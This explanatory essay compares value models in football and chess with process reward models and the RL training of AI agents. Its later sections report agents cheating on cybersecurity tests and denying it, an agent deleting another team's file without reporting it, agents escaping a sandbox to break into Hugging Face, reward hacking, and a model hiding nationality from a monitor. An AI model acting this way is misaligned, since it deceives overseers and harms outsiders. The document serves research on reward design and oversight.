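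Football models also assume average decisions. Sandholtz and colleagues assume that both teams follow the league's usual policy after the fourth down being evaluated, and they note that earlier studies do the same to keep the calculation manageable. But under that policy, teams kick too often on later fourth downs. For a coach who plans to go for it on those downs too, keeping the ball is worth somewhat more than the model estimates.

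### Chess positions that are equal only for an engine

Chess engines assume far better play than any human can manage. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rated within a tenth of a pawn of equal, across 16.1 million occurrences in Lichess games. After allowing for the players' ratings, the results still favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points. The same positions favoured the same side when Park repeated the measurement on a separate group of accounts, so chance does not explain the pattern. The disadvantaged side also took longer over its moves. However, players choose their openings, and those who enter a position may know it unusually well, so the position itself may not be the cause.

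The gap can be much larger in positions where mistakes are easy to make. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with up to six pieces. It counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The data covered 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 by top tournament players.

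The share of available moves that were blunders affected the error rate more than skill did. Raising that share by 20 percentage points increased errors by more than a 600-point rating advantage reduced them, although a player with such an advantage should score about 97 per cent. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the averages fairly well:

chance of a blunder = b / (c − (c − 1) × b)

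Here b is the share of moves that are blunders, and c is how strongly players favour each sound move over each blunder. The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players.

| Share of moves that are blunders (per cent) | Amateurs' chance of a blunder (per cent) | Top players' chance of a blunder (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 37.5 | 8.3 |

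Suppose a player can choose between two moves that both lead to a draw with perfect play. 90 per cent of the opponent's possible replies to the first move lose, compared with 10 per cent of the replies to the second. A tablebase gives both moves the same value, so both have zero regret. But if a draw counts as half a win and play is perfect after the reply, the first move is worth 0.69 against an amateur and 0.54 against a top player, while the second is worth 0.50 against either.

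Anderson and colleagues suggest that choosing the easier draw could count as a "softer" kind of blunder, but they kept the strict definition for their study. A strict grade is useful because it doesn't change with the opponent. A grade based on amateur play may reward a move that sets a trap but loses against the right reply, which would mislead someone preparing to face a master.

Chess.com, another chess site, changed its grades to reflect human play more closely. As drittman13 explained in *New Classification System in Game Review*, the engine's evaluation sometimes drops because of a weakness that only long and precise play can exploit. The site now calls a move that lowers the evaluation a blunder only if the move also loses material or allows a forced checkmate.

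A more general solution is to model human play directly. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine chess models, called Maia, on 12 million human games each, one model for each band of ratings. The models predicted between 46 and 53 per cent of human moves, and each did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Weakening an engine does not achieve the same result. When the researchers limited how far ahead Stockfish could search, the resulting versions predicted between 33 and 41 per cent of moves, and the strongest version was the best predictor even of weak players' moves.

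*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version, Maia-3, takes both players' ratings into account and predicts 57.1 per cent of moves correctly. Maia-3 also predicts the result of the game, which amounts to a state value that assumes two humans with those ratings will play on. These values could be inaccurate even if the model predicts moves well, so an evaluator would need to check their calibration.

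*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the next player matters in chess. Each side paired a strong program with a weak one, a Maia model that imitates players from roughly the bottom fifth of Lichess, and a coin toss before every move decided which of them would play it. One of the strong programs chose its moves by averaging over who might play the next two moves. Its team scored 66.5 per cent against a team led by the engine Leela, although the program alone scored only 14 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess. Leela's moves were stronger only if Leela, or an equally good player, followed them up.

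### Which model finishes the work

In AI, the value of a step depends on the model that completes the rollouts. Math-Shepherd's hard label marks a step as correct if at least one rollout reaches the right answer. If a strong model still reaches the right answer 30 per cent of the time after a wrong step, the label would mark that step as correct in 94 per cent of cases with eight rollouts. If a weak model succeeds only 5 per cent of the time after a correct step, the label would mark that step as wrong in 66 per cent of cases.

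Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained scorers on labels from rollouts, from an AI judge and from people, then tested them on two tasks. One was to find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there was none. The other was to choose the best of eight solutions. The score for the error-finding task, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, and is low if either is low.

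| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Right answers when choosing among eight (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| AI judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes, even with less than a third as much data. The order was reversed for choosing solutions, but the differences were small. Taking the most common of the eight answers reached 66.2 per cent, better than all three scorers. Zhang and colleagues explain that rollouts measure the chance of future success rather than whether the step is correct. The difference is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the mistake in 3.8 per cent of these, compared with 38.2 per cent for the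 same base model trained on human labels.

When grading by expected value, a slip that the system will almost certainly repair should get a mild grade, because it does little harm to the chance of success. That grade is not evidence that the step was correct. Whether scores measure correctness or the chance of success also affects how to combine them. An evaluator can multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, as Lightman and colleagues did. But rollout scores already estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues got better results by using only the last score.

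They also tried keeping only the solutions where the rollouts and the AI judge agreed on where the mistake was. This left about 40 per cent of the data, but a scorer trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step scores should measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of success, rather than mainly correctness. A model may need a repetitive or even a wrong step to reach the answer. They measure progress with rollouts from a separate model, which they call the *prover* (the "helper" in the formula that Lee and colleagues quote). The measured progress is close to zero if the prover is so weak that it fails after every step, or so strong that it succeeds after every step.

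One way to make a stronger prover is to let the original model try K times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a perfect checker picks the best one, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the original model succeeds 20 per cent of the time after a good step and 5 per cent after a bad one:

| Attempts (K) | Success after the good step (per cent) | Success after the bad step (per cent) | Difference (points) |
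|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 59 | 19 | 40 |
| 32 | 99.9 | 81 | 19 |
| 128 | 100 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The experiments followed this pattern. When a small Gemma model searched for solutions step by step, a prover with four attempts gave better results than one with two or 32. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the model itself. Searching with progress scores was more than 8 per cent more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome scorer, and needed between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation to do equally well. In training, progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent over outcome rewards alone. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success from that point, the model learned only to rephrase the question, because the prover could still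 solve the problem.

A later comparison by Lee and colleagues gives partial support. They trained scorers on the same 80,000 solutions, with labels either from plain rollouts or from the method with a prover. Using the prover raised the score on PRMBench, which tests whether scorers recognise different kinds of faulty step, from 38.8 to 49.6. It raised accuracy on mathematics problems only from 45.4 to 47.2 per cent, and it required 2.4 times as much generated text. Lee and colleagues' own method, which bases labels on the model's probabilities, reached 58.8 on PRMBench with a small fraction of the computation.

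Setlur and colleagues chose provers by how much they helped another model find answers, which is a different purpose from grading decisions. If an agent will finish its own work, the fairest way to grade it is to assume that the same agent continues, as GRAFT and progress advantage both do in different ways. If the agent will hand over to a person or a weaker system, that successor should finish the rollouts. An agent that leaves behind a clever but unreadable program may get a good grade if the rollouts assume it continues the work itself, but a bad one if they assume a successor takes over.

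### Points, wins and caution

The choice of goal can change a decision's grade as much as the assumption about who plays afterwards. On fourth down two yards from the goal line early in a game, going for the touchdown is worth about 3.6 points and kicking a field goal 2.4. If the same fourth down is the last play of the game and the team is two points behind, the field goal wins almost every time and the touchdown attempt only three times in seven. A grade based on expected points would still favour the touchdown attempt, while one based on win probability would strongly favour the kick.

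Coaches may also care about more than the average result. Sandholtz and colleagues assumed that coaches had chosen correctly by their own standards and tried to work out what those standards were. In their model, a coach judges each option by a *quantile* of the value of the resulting situation. The 20 per cent quantile, for example, is the level that this value falls below 20 per cent of the time. A coach who maximises a low quantile is cautious, because he judges each option by how it turns out when things go badly.

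In Frankfurt, going for it would have left the Patriots with a 32.5 per cent chance of winning 52 times in 100 and a 49.9 per cent chance otherwise. A field goal attempt would have left them with a 32.0 per cent chance 10 times in 100 and a 40.6 per cent chance otherwise. The field goal is the best choice for every quantile between 10 and 52 per cent, and going for it is best for all the others. Belichick's kick has a regret of 1.1 percentage points if the goal is to maximise the average chance of winning, but no regret if the goal is to maximise the 20 per cent quantile.

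Sandholtz and colleagues applied the idea to the 2014 to 2022 seasons. They used expected points and searched for the quantiles that made coaches' choices look least mistaken, which were generally low. Coaches tolerated more risk in the opponents' half than in their own, and more in later seasons. With four yards to gain at the 38-yard line, the best choice changes from punting to kicking a field goal to going for it as the quantile rises.

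This shows that a consistent taste for caution could explain much of what coaches do, but the method can't show that it does. The method assumes that the choices were right, so it will produce a best-fitting quantile even for a coach who misjudges the odds. The trend over time fits either explanation. The distinction may not matter much to a team's owner, because a coach who kicks to avoid blame wins fewer games, even though he is pursuing his own goal competently.

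### When success includes cheating

An AI agent's stated goal is usually to pass a test, and it can often pass without doing the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some agents instead searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the testing software's files. With ordinary instructions, agents passed in 41.5 per cent of runs but passed without cheating in only 26.1 per cent, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating.

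A value model fitted to passes would learn that these shortcuts work. Suppose an agent has a 26 per cent chance of finding the flag honestly and a 95 per cent chance once it opens a published solution. Opening the solution would then earn +69 points, and an agent that kept working honestly would seem to have made a mistake of the same size. Cheating also distorts the grades of honest steps. If the model that completes the rollouts often cheats, every state from which it can cheat gets a high value, whatever the agent did to reach it.

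The size of this error depends on which agents produced the runs. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest, 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A test that measured only free space would have recorded this run as a success.

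In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues gave −1 to both policy violations and factual mistakes, and 8.0 per cent of the steps in successful customer-service runs got that label. An agent might, for example, break a policy by accepting a customer's claim without checking it. If the claim happens to be true, the task still succeeds, and a value model fitted to success has no basis for scoring the step lower.

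The obvious remedy is to count a pass as a failure if the agent cheated, but someone has to find the cheating, and the agent may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An imperfect audit also leaves some incentive to cheat. If auditors catch four cheats in five, a shortcut that always passes still has a value of 0.2, which is higher than the value of honest work on any task where honest work succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time.

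Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not enough. In the runs that Kouremetis examined, explicit warnings and a list of forbidden methods cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Some agents switched from searching the web to probing the testing system, and four models cheated more when told not to.

### Rare but severe harm

An average can also hide a small chance of severe harm. Suppose one method succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time and a second succeeds 82 per cent of the time, but the second also destroys a customer's data once in 1,000 runs. The second method is better by two percentage points if only success is graded. If destroying the data is as bad as 100 failed tasks, the second method's value falls by 10 points and the first is better by eight. The two methods are equal if the harm is as bad as 20 failed tasks.

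Scoring actions by a low quantile of their outcomes would not solve this problem, because even the 1 per cent quantile is unaffected by a harm that happens once in 1,000 runs. The evaluator has to assign the harm an explicit negative value, or set a limit on its probability and reject any action that exceeds it. Either way, the evaluator needs an estimate of that probability, which rollouts seldom provide. A set of 800 rollouts, enough to compare two ordinary success rates, has a 45 per cent chance of containing no case of the harm. The evaluator would need about 3,000 rollouts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

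Cheating rates are also a poor measure of severity, because a run counts once whether the agent deletes a spare file or attacks a stranger's computer. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the AI Security Institute. If a value model counts only whether the agent got the answers, an attack that obtains them raises the grade no matter how much it harms outsiders.

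## Training an agent on the evaluator's estimates

A value model that is good enough to grade an agent may not be good enough to train one. Suppose a model is exactly right about 999 of every 1,000 states an agent reaches, but gives the last one a value of 0.9 when success from there is impossible. Its average error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which a calibration test would barely detect. But reinforcement learning makes an agent repeat whatever scored well. If the agent can reach the overrated state at will, and the other states are worth about 0.5, training will lead it there every time, and the average error on its runs will rise to 90 percentage points.

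Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that the agent's designers would not want. It can happen without the agent understanding the value model or intending to fool it. The agent tries many actions during training, which reinforces those with high scores, including the ones that the value model overrates. This is the optimizer's curse again, but training also changes which states the agent visits, and may take it to states unlike any in the value model's data.

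### Why DeepSeek trained on final answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1. An early version, R1-Zero, earned rewards only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the required format. During training, its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for leaving process reward models out of this training:

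- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to collect on a large scale.
- A learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek drew these reasons from experience and gives no measurements in the discussion to support them. It adds that the failures don't prove the approach can't work, and that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the answer. It limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

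### How agents exploit step scores

One cause of hacking is the way training adds up the scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Suppose a solution has three planning steps that score +1 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −1. The four steps get credits of +2, +1, 0 and −1. Training makes the early planning more likely and the calculation less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving the problem.

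*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour and replaces the sum with the minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In the example, all four steps get −1. With this change, training on step scores matched training on final answers in about 30 per cent as many training steps, whereas training on the sum collapsed almost at once. Adding a 10 per cent share of checked final answers gave the best model, which averaged 53.3 per cent on five sets of mathematics problems.

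The minimum did not remove every exploit. Cheng and colleagues also describe models that wrote one step or none, which leaves a scorer little to mark down. Training collapsed within five updates when the program that checked final answers accepted long, repetitive ones as correct.

Later work suggests that the same method delays hacking more than it prevents it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training with a conventional scorer collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations for one 7-billion-parameter model and after several hundred for a smaller one. An unsupervised scorer held up better, but with another 7-billion-parameter model, both scorers led to hacking before training finished.

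In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two public scorers. They searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They also trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems, with a scorer as its only source of reward, and measured how often the model's answers were right.

| Scorer | Score of flawed solutions, before and after adding the tokens | Score reached in training | Accuracy in training |
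|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24, 0.95 | Above 0.8 | At most 3–4 per cent |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.66, 0.44 | 1.0 | Fell to 0 per cent |

The Qwen scorer resisted the deliberate attack but failed within 100 steps of ordinary training. The model being trained had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains none of the mistakes this scorer is meant to detect. A strong prover caused a similar failure for Setlur and colleagues, whose model learned only to rephrase the question.

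The model trained with the Skywork scorer wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see how much of its higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43 per cent of the gain.

The model was small and could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so it had few ways to raise its score by giving better answers. The experiment shows that scores can rise without any improvement in the answers, but not how often this would happen with a capable model on problems it could solve. Cheng and colleagues got better results with models that could already solve many of their problems.

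### Tying step scores to the final answer

A developer who can check final answers doesn't have to rely on the scorer alone. PROGRS, a method that Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, samples several solutions to each problem and calculates:

- credit for a correct solution = outcome credit + λ × score
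- credit for a wrong solution = outcome credit + λ × (score − average score of the wrong solutions)

The outcome credit compares the solution's result with the group's average, as in GRPO, and λ sets the weight of the step scores. In one example, a model had to find the largest possible value of an expression in four variables. It wrongly assumed that all four were equal and reached a wrong answer through otherwise neat reasoning. The scorer gave this solution 0.736, but the wrong solutions in the group averaged 0.643, so its bonus before weighting was only 0.093.

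Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight solutions per problem. It solved 74.9 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of problems, compared with 68.4 per cent when trained on final answers alone. Without the subtraction it solved 67.8 per cent, so the raw scores didn't help. Results were mixed for a 7-billion-parameter model. Trained with PROGRS, it solved 81.5 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 77.3 per cent for the better outcome-only model, but only 57 per cent of problems from another competition, AMC, compared with 66 per cent. These comparisons don't account for the computation needed to run the scorer.

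Rezaei Ravari and colleagues apply the subtraction only to wrong solutions, so besides removing noise, it pushes the model away from wrong answers and strengthens the reward for being right. They argue that it only removes noise and leaves the average direction of training unchanged, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every solution. Their own comparison fits the first explanation. With four solutions per problem, subtracting one average from all solutions gave 63.8 per cent on MATH-500, while subtracting only from the wrong ones gave 74.1.

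On hard problems, PROGRS can also leave the model learning from the step scores alone. This happens when every solution in a group is wrong, because the outcome credits are then all zero. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of its groups of eight solutions will contain no correct one.

### Step rewards that cancel

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add step rewards that cannot change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), they give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add the following to the ordinary reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

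added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor that the agent's training already uses. The potential can be any estimate of the state's value, accurate or not, but it must be zero when the task ends. This method is called *potential-based reward shaping*.

Suppose an agent goes from the start to state A, then to B, then to the end. The potentials are 0.5 at the start, 0.9 at A and 0.2 at B, and there is no discount (γ = 1).

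| Move | Added reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start → A | Φ(A) − Φ(start) | +0.4 |
| A → B | Φ(B) − Φ(A) | −0.7 |
| B → end | 0 − Φ(B) | −0.2 |
| Total | −Φ(start) | −0.5 |

If A is badly overrated, the agent gains 0.4 by going there but loses that gain when it leaves. Going straight from the start to B adds −0.3 and then −0.2, which also totals −0.5. With a discount the terms still cancel, because the first move adds γΦ(A) and the second subtracts it.

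Shaping therefore lowers the total reward of every policy from a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). In terms of action values,

Q with shaping(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action, so the ranking of actions stays the same however wrong the potentials are. Ng and colleagues also proved that any step reward of another form changes the best policy in some tasks. They cite an agent on a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Under potential-based shaping with no discount, the rewards around a full circle add up to zero.

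The cancellation resembles the one in AIVAT, where errors in the value model leave a player's average score unchanged. Unlike AIVAT, shaping doesn't require known probabilities, because it subtracts the value of the state the agent left, rather than an average over the states it might have reached.

Raw step scores lack this protection, because a model that earns +1 for every sensible planning step can raise its total by continuing to plan. If the score were a potential and the agent were rewarded for changes in it, moving between two states worth 1 would add nothing. Rewarding changes in value still fails if training credits each step only with its own change. The agent then gains by entering the overrated state A, and the loss on leaving counts against a different decision, just as an overrated field position favours the offence at the defence's expense. The errors cancel only if training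 credits each decision with all later rewards.

Good potentials can make learning much faster. If Φ is the true value of each state under the best policy, the agent can tell which action is best from the next reward, without waiting for the final result. Potentials from a bad value model can still do harm in practice, because they can slow learning and training may stop before the agent has found the best policy.

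Shaping cannot correct a wrong final reward, because it is guaranteed not to change which behavior earns the most overall. For example, one cybersecurity agent's chance of passing rises by 69 percentage points when it opens a published solution. An overseer could set the potential of every state after the cheat to zero, so that opening the solution brings an immediate penalty. But the pass at the end then earns more, which offsets the penalty. Cheating remains 69 points better overall, so the step rewards cannot make the agent prefer honest work.

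### Training one step at a time

A method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) takes the opposite approach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, aim to stop agents from exploiting the final reward through plans that no human has understood. Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
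2. An overseer estimates how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The agent receives this estimate, called approval, plus any reward that the step earns immediately.
4. Training adjusts the agent's choice of that step using only this sum. Rewards from later steps do not count towards it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action's credit is its immediate reward plus the expected later rewards. MONA replaces the expected later rewards with the overseer's approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer judged each step worthwhile in advance. If an early step would raise the agent's reward only by making a later measurement easier to manipulate, the agent gets no credit for it unless the overseer approves of it.

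Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings designed to tempt an agent. In the first two, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected the first step.

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. It earned a reward for valid tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

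The same kind of model rewrote a loan application as a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from that summary. The researchers biased the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. A Welsh applicant's summary called the loan small and the job stable, while an otherwise identical English applicant's summary raised doubts about the same facts. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

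In a simple grid world, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees the box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the data released with MONA, that agents with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of runs. Agents trained with MONA never blocked it, and performed the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

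These results show that the method works as designed in small settings where the researchers knew what the exploit would be. The language-model tasks had only two steps. MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as writing code in the coding task that recognises each test and returns the expected output. An agent can also gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge researcher Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained one step at a time may still learn to plan ahead for goals of its own. MONA removes a reason for training to produce such plans, but doesn't guarantee that they are absent.

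### Dependence on the overseer's foresight

The normal way to get accurate grades is to estimate approval from rollouts. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications, having a frozen copy of a model finish each task and using its result as the approval. The exploit returned, with the agent again hiding the nationality in the tone of its summary, because the frozen model used the hint to make "better" decisions. A rollout measures how much a step raises the final reward, so if that reward is flawed, a more accurate estimate reproduces the flaw more closely. For MONA, the overseer has to judge whether the plan makes sense without using the results it produces.

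Delegating the judgement to a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer set up a prediction market on the loan decisions, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why.

Agents in the grid world still learned the task when the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval. When the approval was very noisy, though, training had to look several steps ahead, which also made camera-blocking more likely. An agent trained with MONA also cannot learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. Because of this limitation, they do not recommend MONA for current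 systems, whose mistakes they consider easier to detect and less dangerous than those of future ones.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid world with a learned model. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera, but it performed the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent this incompetent has little opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

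Potential-based shaping and MONA protect against different errors. Shaping makes errors in the step estimates harmless in the long run but does not stop the agent from exploiting the final reward. MONA blocks exploits of the final reward that take several steps, but errors in the overseer's estimates directly affect what the agent learns. Shaping is safer when a developer trusts the final measurement more than the overseer's judgement, and MONA is safer when the reverse is true.

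### The scoreboard as a check

Football coaches of Romer's time would have been poor overseers for MONA, because by his analysis they kicked far too often, and an agent trained on their approval would have learned to do the same. Romer identified the mistake from records of past results, and coaches' decisions have since moved much closer to those the models favour. Between 1998 and 2000, coaches went for it on about 10 per cent of the fourth downs where Romer's analysis favoured it. From 2018 to 2022, by Brill and colleagues' figures, they went for it on 49 per cent of the plays where the model favoured it with confidence. The comparison is rough because the two analyses select plays differently.

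A coach who follows a model may get good grades from it, but he keeps his job by winning games. If the model overrates some position, reaching it more often won't help him, but it will raise the reward of an agent trained on the model's estimates.

Large errors show up in win totals much faster than small ones. If bad advice cost a team two wins in a 16-game season, comparing eight teams that followed it with eight that didn't would show a gap of two standard errors in a single season. Lopez estimates that better fourth-down decisions add only 0.22 wins a season. Detecting that gain from wins alone would take about 40 seasons, even if half the league followed the models and half ignored them.

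Analysts can test parts of the model sooner. Its advice depends on how often fourth-down attempts succeed, and 500 attempts are enough to estimate the average success rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. Brill and colleagues report that this rate has not fallen as coaches have gone for it more often, so this part of the model has held up.

AI overseers can make a similar check when they have a result that neither the agent nor the scorer can influence, such as a known mathematics answer or the outcome of hidden software tests. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the Skywork scorer's values rose above 0.8 while at most 4 per cent of answers were right, so checking ten answers would have been enough to reveal the problem. Smaller discrepancies take more checks to detect. If an agent succeeds about half the time, someone would need to check about 400 runs before a five-point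 overestimate was twice the standard error. The runs must come from the agent after training, because the scorer may have been accurate only on the states that the agent visited before.

Many tasks have no such result. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point to creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by agents, where several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality may depend on long-term consequences. They conclude that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. If an agent advises on a policy whose effects take decades to appear, the developer may have only the overseer's opinion of each step and no way to check whether it was right.

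Even a good check can lose its value if developers use it as a reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria, because the agent may learn to behave badly in ways the monitor misses. A developer with only a few trustworthy checks therefore has a reason to keep some out of training and use them only to test whether the scores still match the results.
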